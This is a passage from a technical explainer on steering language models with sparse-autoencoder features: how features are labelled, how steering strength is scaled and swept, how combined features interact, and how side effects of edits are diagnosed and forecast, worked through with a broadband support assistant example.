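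### Labels based on outputs

It makes sense to base a label used for steering on what the feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One gives GPT-4o mini the 50 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, and asks for a description. The other turns the feature up on 32 short passages, records which tokens become more or less likely, and bases the description on those tokens.

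The researchers tested whether each label described what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. For the output test, the researchers generated text while turning up the feature, and did the same with two random features. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts best fitted the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

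On features from Gemma 2's residual stream, the usual labels passed the output test 49% of the time, and labels written from promoted and suppressed tokens passed 57%. The usual labels did better on the input test. Labels based on both kinds of evidence did better than labels based on either kind alone, by 6 to 10 points on Gemma 2.

The text that activates a feature and the words the feature promotes can reveal different parts of one mechanism. One feature was active on sentences about business competition, and turning it up promoted words about war. Together, these findings suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who knew only about the first finding and turned the feature up to get more competitive sales copy would have promoted words about war.

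The researchers also compared the two labels for 100 features where both had passed their tests. The labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear connection for 13. So a manager could have two labels for the same feature that both passed their tests and still not know what to expect from it.

Output-based labels can describe only what single tokens express, so they don't capture a manner such as patience well. The labelling method also doesn't distinguish the words a feature promotes from those it suppresses, so a feature labelled "apologies" could stop the model from apologising.

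### Detecting a concept and changing it

The difference between detecting and steering also appears outside SAEs. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, built directions for chosen concepts in several ways and compared them on 15 tasks and 10 language models. Some directions came from *activation values*, the numbers the model computes once a concept has appeared in the text. Others came from *gradients*, which describe how a small change inside the model would affect the probability of a chosen next word.

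The next word in a sentence might be either "he" or "she". Once the model has read "she", a detector can use its activations to identify the pronoun as feminine. But an edit has to act before the pronoun appears. At that point the activations are the same whichever word comes next, while the gradient shows which way to push them to get "she".

Consistent with this account, activation values gave the best detectors and gradients gave the best edits. At a suitable layer, adding a direction built from activation gradients to the residual stream changed the model's predictions about twice as much as adding one built from activation values. SAE features had the smallest effect of all the methods, shifting the probability of the target word by 5 percentage points on average. Choosing them from activations just before the word raised the average shift to 7.5 points.

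Drechsel and Herbold measured the effect on one word at a time, so their ranking may not hold for whole replies. The ranking still suggests that the broadband company shouldn't expect one feature to both detect upset customers and produce the friendly tone.

### The dispute over weak steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a case against SAEs that other researchers have been responding to since. They took 500 labels for each of four layers in two Gemma models and steered with the feature behind each label. GPT-4o mini rated how well the replies expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The SAE features averaged 0.165 out of 2. Steering with a simple difference between average activations scored 0.239, and putting the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

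Wu and colleagues had considered that the labels might be at fault. In a second version, they replaced each labelled feature with the one that best separated texts containing the concept from texts without it. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. They still attributed the poor results at least partly to the labels, which they described as skewed towards single tokens.

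Arad and colleagues replied that features should not be selected for detection. They repeated the test on the larger Gemma model and dropped every feature with an output score below 0.1. The average rose to 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other, roughly three times the published figures. Part of that gain came from rerunning the test, since their scores without the filter were already 0.293 and 0.387. The filter improved those scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2.

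The filter also removed concepts whose features failed from the SAE's average score, while the published scores for the other methods still covered every concept. This matters for a translator because a person who asks for one of the missing concepts gets no edit.

*Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, replaced the labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. The researchers looked for features active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and on few tokens elsewhere. They then removed features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches for each site.

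| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | *Steering LLMs?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | A language model | The same labels | Tags chosen by people |
| Features in the average | All 500 per layer | Those with a high output score | The 50 best matches per site |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| SAE score | 0.191 and 0.140 | 0.546 and 0.470 | On several sites, close to a light form of retraining (about 0.6) |

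The reply also chose a separate strength for each feature. This probably explains little of the gap, because Wu and colleagues write that they did the same for each concept, although the reply presented its approach as a departure from the original test. However, the reply used more instructions to choose each strength, which should have made the choice more reliable.

*Steering LLMs?* also reports that prompting, like steering, did better with the new labels, presumably because "baseball" is an easier request than the wordy descriptions in the original test. Some of the improvement therefore came from simpler concepts. But the chosen features still beat randomly chosen ones under the old automatic labels, so the procedure had found better features as well as better names. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which weakens Arad and colleagues' claim that this score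 is the key to selection.

Both critics of the original test are right that it understates what a well-chosen feature can do, but they raised the score largely by leaving weak features out. Their results show that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but are much weaker evidence of whether it contains one for "warmer". The original low score is still the better guide for someone who picks a feature by its automatic label and doesn't test it.

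### Auditing one label

The manager, or more likely an engineer, can check a single entry in an afternoon. A check of "the assistant acknowledges the user's frustration" might go as follows, with the numbers of texts given as suggestions.

1. **Write the test texts.** Collect 20 replies that acknowledge a customer's frustration in varied words, and 20 that don't. Add 20 near misses, such as a reply that uses "frustrating" about a crossword, an angry message from a customer, and a statement that the company values empathy. Wu and colleagues built similar near misses from words with several senses, because easy negatives make every detector look good.

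2. **See when the feature is active.** Count how many texts in each group activate it, and how often it is active on ordinary text. If it misses half of the acknowledgements, look for a more specific feature that covers the rest. If it is active on nearly everything, the label is wrong.

3. **Read the promoted and suppressed tokens.** Keep the two lists separate. A list headed by "sorry" suggests an apology feature, which would fail the manager's specification if every reply began the same way. A list with no obvious theme isn't proof of failure, because a tone may have no characteristic words.

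4. **Steer in both directions.** Turn the feature up and down at several strengths, since a label may hold only at some of them, and use ordinary customer messages that don't already invite sympathy. If nothing happens in one direction, try the other before rejecting the feature.

5. **Have someone match the texts to the label.** For each of ten messages, show a colleague three replies, one steered with this feature and two with unrelated features, and ask which fits the label. By guessing, the colleague would get seven or more right only about 2% of the time.

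6. **Try the neighbours.** Repeat the steering test with the four or five features in the same layer that have the most similar labels or directions, and keep whichever works best.

7. **Record what passed.** Note the model, the dictionary, the layer, the feature's number, the sign and the strengths tested. A feature that passes only the second step can still serve in a condition that switches the edit on. One that passes only the fourth and fifth can go into the edit, with a new label that describes what it did. If anyone retrains the dictionary, the audit has to start again, because the same number will then belong to a different feature.

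## Setting the strength of one feature and of several together

Once a feature has passed its audit, someone still has to decide how strongly to apply it. Suppose the manager of the broadband company asks for replies that are "slightly" warmer. A translator might lower the strength from 0.3 to 0.1, but neither number has a fixed effect. The same strength can leave one model's text unchanged and make another model repeat itself. Within one model, the effect also depends on the layer, the token and the customer's message.

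### Strength relative to the activation

An edit adds a vector to an activation. How much this disturbs the activation depends mostly on the vector's length relative to the activation's own length, called its *norm*. Michael Riegler and Birk Torpmann-Hagen, in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average norms of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, each at the layer they edited. A vector of length 10 is therefore about 29% of the average norm in Llama and 0.6% in Qwen.

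Norms also grow with depth, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *Angular Steering* (2025) found exponential growth in every model it tested, though the pattern differed even between models in the same family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that norms also increase with model size, so a strength that works on a small model will probably be too weak for a larger model in the same family.

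Norms differ between tokens too. If an edit adds *c* units at right angles to an activation of norm *n*, Pythagoras gives the new length, and the activation grows by a factor of

√(n² + c²) / n = √(1 + (c/n)²)

In Qwen, the average activation norm is 1,577 over the prompt tokens and 840 over the tokens the model generates. With *c* = 1,000, an activation of norm 1,577 becomes about 1.18 times as long, and one of norm 840 becomes about 1.55 times as long.

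Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a factor of 1.57 and attributed it to the lower norm of generated tokens, but they measured it on the prompts, where the average norm was 1,577. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that the first token of a prompt can have a disproportionately large norm in Qwen and Llama models, which is a likelier cause. If one token in a 20-token prompt had a norm of 15,000 and the other 19 had norms of 870, the average would be about 1,577, although no token would have a norm close to that. The median would be a more reliable estimate of a typical token's norm.

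The usual remedy is to express strength as a fraction of the norm. Xenos and colleagues used each token's own norm and tried fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so that each fraction gave the same relative strength at every layer and in every model. This causes a problem if the first token has an unusually large norm. At a fraction of 0.2, a token with a norm of 15,000 would receive a push of 3,000 units. Leaving the first token unchanged avoids this.

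A push set to a moderate-sounding fraction of the activation's norm may still be far too large. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) built directions for fear from contrasting examples. The activations had norms of about 244 to 391, but the directions were only 33 to 59 units long. A push as long as the activation would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. The researchers expected this to produce broken text, so they used a smaller reference scale.

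For the support assistant, a sensible unit of strength would be the distance between the average activation for cold replies and the average for warm ones. A strength of 1 would then move a typical cold reply's activation to that of a typical warm one. "Slightly" might start at 0.2 and be adjusted from there, because the edited model's writing may not change in proportion to the strength.

### Why more strength can give less of the behaviour

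Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically what happens as strength rises. In their simplified model, steering changes the probability *p(z)* of each possible next token *z* to

p′(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

Here *M(z)* says how much more likely the token is after texts that show the concept than after texts that don't, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a reply can begin with one of three words:

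| Strength *α* | "Your" (M = 0) | "Thanks" (M = 1) | "Sorry" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| 3 | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| 6 | Under 1% | 2% | 98% |

As the strength increases, "Thanks" becomes more likely and then less likely, even though warm replies use it more than cold ones do. Only the word with the highest *M* keeps rising, until every reply begins with it. The strength at which "Thanks" peaks also depends on the starting probabilities, which vary with the customer's message. A strength that suits a complaint about an outage may be too high for a question about a bill.

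In eleven real models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw most tokens rise and fall in this way. As strength increased, the share of replies that showed the target concept usually changed little at first, then rose steeply, then levelled off. At very high strength, the added direction outweighs everything else in the activation and the output stops depending on the prompt, so a strong enough push towards hair words produces "hair hair hair" whatever the user asked.

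The theory also predicts that, at small strengths, the model's general ability to predict text worsens with the square of the strength. Doubling a weak edit should therefore roughly quadruple the harm, and even a very weak edit should do some. The experiments showed the same U-shaped curve around zero strength. However, the mathematics assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept, and the researchers tested directions built from contrasting texts, so SAE features may fit these predictions less closely.

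Individual cases are less orderly than averages. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) raised SAE features in two small Gemma 3 models by one, two and four standard deviations of each feature's activation while the models answered multiple-choice questions. They measured how far this moved the gap between the scores of the right answer and the strongest wrong one. The average movement grew from 0.164 to 0.268, but the movement in individual cases grew at both steps in only 51.8% of the 8,256 feature-question pairs, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen features.

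Chance alone would put the three results in rising order only a sixth of the time, so strength clearly matters. Still, on nearly half of the questions, a stronger edit had less effect at some point than a weaker one. Someone who tunes an edit on a single example could easily conclude that it needs more strength when it needs less.

The format of the test also matters, because a behaviour that changes steadily with strength on multiple-choice questions won't necessarily do so in conversation. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used two-option questions to choose strengths for several behaviours, then had the models write freely. For sycophancy, a judge's average score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.35 with the edit reversed, 2.29 without it and 2.77 with it. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering in either direction on hallucination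 raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour, so the small differences may be noise.

### One feature, two voices

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that testing a feature at a single strength can also give the wrong idea of what it does. They asked three models open questions about themselves, such as what fascinates them, and practical questions about recipes and cars. They then looked for SAE features that were more active in the models' self-descriptions and tested them on a grid.

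Each column of the grid is a strength, and each row is something to add to the activations: one feature, several features together, or a random direction that disturbs them by about the same amount. Someone who checks a label by turning up one feature to a typical strength fills in only one cell.

One of Qwen's features had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because the answers that activated it often began by denying personal thoughts or emotions. The researchers collected 96 answers at each of five strengths to questions such as "Are you sentient?":

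| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Variety of words, relative to no edit | Answers free of heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Turning the feature up replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative voice, in lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection", although the label implied that the disclaimers would remain or increase. At +1,000 the answers began to repeat themselves. In two separate runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the feature from answers at +500, with no information about where the answers came from. Both labels described a philosophical framing applied to any topic.

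The evidence from Qwen is weak because only 12 of its 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition. Gemma provides better evidence because its word variety stayed at 0.98 of the usual level when a similar feature was turned down to −200. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, but the share of answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. A company that suppressed this feature to remove disclaimers would have got an assistant that speaks as a group.

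By contrast, a feature labelled as being about humans creating art steadily increased Qwen's philosophical vocabulary up to a strength of +500, with only a slight drop at +1,000. Another feature, for metaphysical questions, seemed to reverse its effect at high strength, but 88.9% of those outputs were word loops or jumbled tokens. A drop at high strength is therefore evidence of a second behaviour only if the text is still coherent.

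The researchers then screened Qwen's 50 top-ranked features for similar switches, using 12,000 generated answers and a rule they set in advance. The rule flagged one feature, whose outputs turned out to be comma-separated lists of words. This doesn't show that switches are rare, because strengths high enough to change Qwen's style had usually damaged its text already, and the researchers didn't screen the other two models.

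### What the usual coherence checks miss

That screen depended on an automatic check for broken text, and the check was faulty. The standard detector flags an answer if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times in a row. It catches "hair hair hair hair hair hair", but it would pass this reply:

"We are here to help you with care. We are here to help you with warmth."

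No word is immediately repeated, but only 9 of the 16 words are distinct, a ratio of 0.56. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used this ratio to measure variety, always relative to unedited answers to the same prompts. When they turned up three of Qwen's features together in one test, variety on practical questions fell to 0.35 of its usual level and every answer contained heavy repetition. The standard detector flagged no broken text.

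Variety can't replace the detector, though. When the researchers turned three unrelated features down, variety rose to 1.17 times its usual level while the detector flagged 54.2% of the answers. The variety ratio also falls as a text gets longer, so an edit that lengthens replies would look worse than it is unless the company compares passages of equal length. Numbered instructions repeat phrases by design, which is another reason to compare each answer with an unedited one.

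Another common check measures how surprising the edited text is to the unedited model, on the assumption that nonsense is hard to predict. In this study, the results were the reverse of what the check should produce. The comma-separated word lists passed, at 1.3 times the usual surprise, because recycled phrases are easy to predict. The contemplative voice failed, at 6.8 times the usual level. A successful change of manner should be hard for the unedited model to predict, so this check would penalise the warmer assistant for the intended change.

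The researchers chose their thresholds by inspection and didn't compare them with human ratings. Approving a strength for a support assistant would be unwise unless someone had checked it by reading the replies.

### How much strength a feature needs

Reading replies at many strengths takes time, so it would help to know in advance roughly how much each feature needs. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, define a feature's minimum effective strength as

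α* = the smallest α for which B(α) − B(0) ≥ T

where *B(α)* is the rate of the behaviour at strength *α* and *T* is the smallest increase that counts. They studied refusal, with *T* set to 10 percentage points, 100 prompts and the strengths 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. If a model refuses 20% of requests without the edit, 27% at a strength of 2 and 31% at 3, then *α\** is 3.

They tried to predict *α\** from the SAE alone. For each feature, they averaged the cosine similarity between its direction and the 50 most similar directions in the dictionary. Features with a higher average tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.546 in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, between −0.29 and −0.51 in two layers of the 2B model, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

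This is probably because steering a feature also affects similar directions, which may serve the same behaviour. The neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as those of features that were hard to steer. A low *α\** may therefore mean that the edit changes many features at once, including some that the user did not ask to change.

The prediction ranks features by *α\** but does not estimate its value. A regression to estimate *α\** explained almost none of the variation, partly because most features in the main test had one of just three values, 2, 3 or 5. In layer 36 of the 9B model, 46% of the features never reached the threshold at the strengths tested. In layer 24 of the 2B model, so many outputs broke down that the researchers excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute the breakdowns to a norm about 2.5 times that of layer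 22, which made the same strengths have a stronger effect.

The relationship failed differently on Qwen3-8B. Crowding was unrelated to *α\** among the features that responded, and the features that never responded tended to be more crowded. The method was tested only on refusal and may not work for other behaviours, and the keyword search used to count refusals found only 57.5% of them. The company could use crowding to decide which of several similar features to try first, but it would still need to run the sweep.

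Khan and colleagues removed broken outputs before calculating the refusal rate, which can make a harmful strength look effective. Suppose 60 of 100 replies are broken and 8 of the remaining 40 are warm. Dropping the broken replies gives a success rate of 20%, but they should count as failures, because only 8 customers in 100 would receive a warm reply.

### Several features at once

An edit set usually changes more than one feature, and the pushes add up. If the edit adds the unit directions *dᵢ* with strengths *αᵢ*, the square of the total length is

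‖α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …‖² = Σ αᵢ² + 2 Σ αᵢαⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where the second sum runs over every pair. Four features at right angles, each with a strength of 0.3, together push as far as one feature at 0.6. Directions that partly agree push further still.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder about the cosmos. The cosines between them were −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the combined push was √(3 + 2 × 0.328), or 1.91, times as long as a single one. Turning any one of the three down to −500 left Qwen's practical answers intact, but turning all three down to −500 together ruined them. A tomato soup recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+", while an explanation of car engines repeated "high-pressure" over and over.

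This comparison isn't fair to the combination, because it pushed nearly twice as far. The researchers therefore also tested the philosophy feature alone at −1,000, as well as 50 random directions of the same length. All of these disturbed the activations about equally. They then counted answers with invented codes where the content should be:

| What the edit added | Answers with invented codes |
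|---|---|
| Three features at −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy feature at −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions at −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features at −500 | 0 of 360 |

The size of the push alone clearly doesn't explain the codes. Most of the six hits for random directions were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The evidence that the single feature doesn't explain them is weaker, because one answer in 90 and seven in 72 are small counts with overlapping margins of error. The other sets of three also damaged answers, and the standard detector flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of them. Only the original set kept the format of a recipe but removed its content.

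Comparing the effect of turning up one feature with that of turning up several can mislead if the total pushes differ in length. At +500, the three features together put philosophical words into 88.9% of Qwen's practical answers, while the philosophy feature alone put them into none. At +1,000, which matches the length of the combined push, the philosophy feature alone put them into 55.6%. Most of the apparent difference was therefore due to the length of the push.

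On Gemma, three features at +200 broke 58.3% of practical answers, and random directions of the same length broke 1.7%. One of the features alone at +200 broke none, but at +400, a slightly stronger push than the three combined, it broke 38.9%. On Llama, three features turned down together broke 20.8% of practical answers, and one feature with a push of equal length broke 12.5%, with almost the same loss of variety. In the studies of all three models, feature directions did more harm than random ones. The evidence that a combination does more harm than one equally strong push is much weaker.

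#### Unequal partners and interactions

Combining features can also weaken the behaviour the person wanted. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that when directions have different lengths, the longest can dominate the sum, and the longest direction changes from layer to layer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) combined two traits at a time in several ways. Every method weakened the traits by at least 15%, and one trait often crowded out the other. Giving both directions the same length at a single layer was the best compromise, but the traits still came through unevenly.

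Testing features one at a time doesn't reliably show what they will do together. Suppose that turning up acknowledgement on its own makes people prefer the edited replies 10 percentage points more often, and turning down bureaucratic language on its own adds 8 points. If making both changes adds only 12 points instead of 18, the interaction is −6 points, perhaps because both changes mostly replace the same stiff opening sentence.

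Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how 16 published steering features interact in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested 1,024 combinations of the features on 1,400 difficult exam questions, used half of the combinations to estimate each feature's effect, and predicted the results for the other half. Predictions that simply added the individual effects had a correlation of 0.587 with the measured results. Including an interaction for each of the 120 pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.779, but still left about 39% of the variation unexplained.

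Features combined far more simply when the researchers kept or removed contributions that the model produced itself. In that experiment, adding up single effects gave an average rank correlation of 0.978. Pushing features beyond the values the model gives them may make them interact, although the two experiments also measured different behaviours.

Short edit sets are much easier to test. Three features have only 8 on/off combinations, so a company can try them all, but ten features have 1,024. If two edit sets perform about equally well, the shorter one is the better choice.

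### Running the sweep

The broadband company can combine these results in one planned sweep. To set the scale, an engineer first runs the unedited assistant on about 50 customer messages and records the activation norms of the generated tokens at the layer to be edited. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* found that these norms are nearly constant across positions in most instruction-tuned models. The engineer then uses the median norm as the unit of strength, scales each feature's direction to length 1, and leaves the first token of the prompt unedited.

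The engineer tries each feature alone at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 of the median norm, in both directions. The engineer then tries the whole edit set at the same total lengths, keeping the proportions between its features fixed, and adds finer steps wherever the text starts to change. The test messages should include complaints, where warmth belongs, and plain requests, such as how to reset a router, where damage is easier to notice.

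At every strength, the engineer should run controls of the same length as the edit. Testing ten random directions shows how any disturbance of that size changes the replies, and testing each feature alone at the full length of the combined push shows whether the combination adds anything. Two separate runs of the unedited assistant show how much replies vary by chance. When there are only a few edits, the engineer should also test every on-off combination at the strength that looks best.

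At each strength, the engineer records the standard detector's flags, the variety of words in passages of equal length, and the share of replies that repeat a five-word sequence. Someone also reads 20 replies without knowing which strength produced them. Any reply the reader rejects counts against the edit.

The company should write down the stopping rule before it sees any results. One possible rule is to increase the strength from zero and stop as soon as variety falls below 0.95 of its usual level or more than 1% of replies are broken. Among the strengths below that point, the company takes the *smallest* one that meets the specification's limits of at least 70% preferred and at most 5% excessive. An invented sweep might look like this:

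| Strength | Edited reply preferred | Called excessive | Variety of words | Broken replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 1% | 0.99 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 75% | 3% | 0.97 | 0.5% |
| 0.20 | 79% | 8% | 0.92 | 2% |
| 0.40 | 58% | 41% | 0.51 | 11% |

The rule selects 0.15. A rule that looked only for the warmest replies would have selected 0.20, which customers would call excessive too often.

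The chosen strength then has to work on new messages, because the best result in a sweep is partly luck. From a few strengths, Raj picked the most effective one that kept losses on three standard tests within a limit. He did this for seven behaviours in four models, pushing each behaviour in both directions, which gave 56 cases. When the limit was 1 percentage point, the best choice in 32 cases was no edit. Of the other 24, only 9 stayed both effective and within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 edits did.

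The average gain in the behaviour was almost the same on new questions (0.124) as in the sweep (0.125). Most failures on the new questions came from exceeding the limit on losses, although a 1-point limit is so tight that the margin of error alone could account for some of them. Raj didn't choose another strength after a failure, and the company shouldn't either, because trying several strengths on the same new messages would make those messages part of the sweep. If 0.15 fails, the engineer should return to the choice of features and set aside fresh messages for the next attempt.

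## Why an edit changes behaviour nobody asked about, and how far this can be predicted

At the strength chosen from the sweep, the broadband company's assistant sounds warmer and its text is undamaged. It may also have started to agree with customers who are wrong about their bills. The sweep would not have detected this, because it measured only warmth and damage to the text. Such a *side effect* can arise in three ways, which need different repairs.

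**A feature can have several roles.** The feature labelled "the assistant acknowledges the user's frustration" may also be active whenever an assistant gives in to a customer. The feature would then produce both sympathy and concessions, and no steering strength would produce only one of them.

Because of superposition, a model's feature directions are rarely all perpendicular, so pushing an activation along one also moves it along any overlapping directions.

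An edit at one layer changes the input to every later layer, so it can change what those layers do as well. If the model was trained on conversations in which sympathy usually came before a refund, an edit that adds sympathy at one layer may lead later layers to make the offer of a refund more likely.

### The overlap calculation

Suppose that *d* = (1, 0) is the direction for sympathy and *n* = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for agreeing with the customer. Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity *c* is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the current activation *h* is (2, 5), its position along the agreement direction is

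h · n = 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.2

An edit that adds 10 units of sympathy gives *h′* = (12, 5), and

h′ · n = 12 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 11.2

Agreement has risen by *αc* = 10 × 0.6 = 6 units. Khan and colleagues give this rule as an approximation. The SAE's encoder may not match the feature's direction exactly, and a neighbour that is off may stay off after a small push.

Measured cosines between features are large enough to matter. For the refusal features that Khan and colleagues tested in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine with the closest neighbour was 0.392 in a dictionary of 16,000 features and 0.547 in one of 65,000. Two random directions in that model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. At *α* = 10, an average feature from the larger dictionary would move its closest neighbour by about 5.5 units. Some of this movement is harmless, because a close neighbour may be another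 fragment of the same concept.

Overlaps that look minor on their own can also add up across an edit set. Suppose acknowledgement has a cosine of 0.4 with agreement, and bureaucratic language has one of −0.3. With strengths of 0.3 and −0.2, the two entries together move agreement by 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18 units.

An engineer can remove the shared part from the edit:

d − cn = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

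Adding ten units of this leaves agreement at 5.2 but adds only 6.4 units of sympathy. Raising *α* to 15.6 restores the full 10 units, but makes the push 12.5 units long instead of 10. Removing the overlap with every neighbour would leave little of the original direction.

### Responses in later layers

The overlap rule covers only the layer where the edit takes place. For later layers, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses a first-order formula:

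Δuⱼ ≈ α ∇φⱼ(h) · d

Here *φⱼ(h)* is the value of a later feature *j* as a function of the activation *h* at the edited layer. The gradient *∇φⱼ(h)* gives how fast that value changes as each number in *h* changes.

Suppose a later feature for offering compensation has the gradient (0.3, 0.1) when a customer reports an outage. Adding ten units of sympathy raises that feature by about 3, even if the edited layer has no feature for compensation. When a customer asks about opening hours, the gradient might be (0.01, 0.1), and the same edit would raise the feature by only 0.1. This kind of side effect can therefore be strong in one conversation and absent from another.

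If the gradient equals a neighbour's direction *n*, the formula gives *αc* again. A high cosine therefore predicts a later change only to the extent that the later layers use that neighbour's direction.

The formula works best for weak edits because, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out, the terms it leaves out grow with the square of the edit's strength, *α*. If it predicts a change of 3 at *α* = 10 and is off by 0.5, then at *α* = 20 it predicts 6 and is off by about 2. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) adds that the gradient holds only at the activation where it is computed, and that it is useful over a smaller range where the model's response curves sharply.

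### Telling the causes apart

An engineer who finds a side effect can look for these signs:

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Several roles | The texts that activate the feature, or the words it promotes, fall into unrelated groups | Try the narrower features in a larger dictionary |
| Overlap | The edited layer has a direction for the unwanted behaviour with a high cosine | Remove the shared part and run the edit again |
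| Later layers | The unwanted behaviour shows little change at the edited layer and a clear change further on | Hold the later feature at its unedited value |

Testing for overlap first makes sense because it needs only the SAE and one more run. If the side effect persists, the engineer can hold the later compensation feature at the value it has without the edit. If the refunds stop and the warmth remains, later layers were probably producing the refunds separately. If the warmth disappears too, the two behaviours probably share a mechanism, and the company needs a different feature.

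General damage from a large push can look like any of these, so the random directions from the sweep are a useful control here too. Another control is to reverse a weak edit. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang and colleagues found that some weak edits improved scores unrelated to the request, and that pushing the other way removed or reversed the gains. They take this as evidence of links between particular concepts, since the effect of a general disturbance should not depend on whether the edit is reversed.

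### How much overlap explains

Checking cosines takes little compute, and some researchers have used it to judge whether an edit is safe. Ong, Sim and colleagues tested how well this works in their paper *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They used contrasting prompts to build directions for 67 behaviours. They then steered three models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one Qwen2.5, with each direction that reliably changed the behaviour it was built for, about 50 per model. The test prompts ranged from coding problems to an angry complaint about a crashing app. A language model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale.

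Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a side effect, or 22 to 33 unrequested changes for each steered behaviour. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The best of several versions of cosine similarity between the directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. A low cosine similarity with the refusal direction was no evidence that an edit would leave refusals unchanged.

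Cosine similarity can't predict side effects much better than this because it is the same whichever of two traits is steered, while the side effects often differ. On the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made replies admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were clear.

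Ong and colleagues did better by estimating what later layers do with a push. From ordinary, unedited replies, they fitted a matrix *W* that predicts a later activation from the one at the edited layer. They also fitted a probe *rⱼ* for each behaviour, a direction that predicts the behaviour's score from the later activation. The forecast for steering with *vᵢ* is

predicted effect on behaviour j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

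This resembles Duan's formula but uses one average response instead of a gradient for each activation. Among the tenth of pairs with the strongest predicted effects, forecasts of whether a behaviour would rise or fall were right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing the matrix made the forecasts worse on all three models, which is decent evidence that later layers contribute something overlap doesn't capture.

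The forecasts are still rough. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.27 and 0.39, whereas two halves of the measurements agreed with each other at 0.79 or more. Knowing which behaviours tend to change under any edit predicted the size of a side effect better than the forecasts did. The scores also depend on a language model's judgement, and blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of the fifteen behaviours the researchers singled out.

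One pattern in the side effects can still help the broadband company. About 64% of the variation fell on a single scale, from terse replies to elaborate ones that explain more and take more initiative. Length itself accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so someone checking a warmer assistant should look for extra advice and unrequested offers even if the replies stay within the length limit.

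### Anthropic's study of social bias

Two years earlier, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had documented side effects of steering with SAE features. The team tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, chosen for their connection with social bias or politics, at nine steering strengths between −20 and 20. They measured general ability with two sets of exam-style questions. To measure bias, they used a standard test covering nine kinds of social bias, along with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. They ran every test on every feature, so they could see changes outside a feature's apparent subject.

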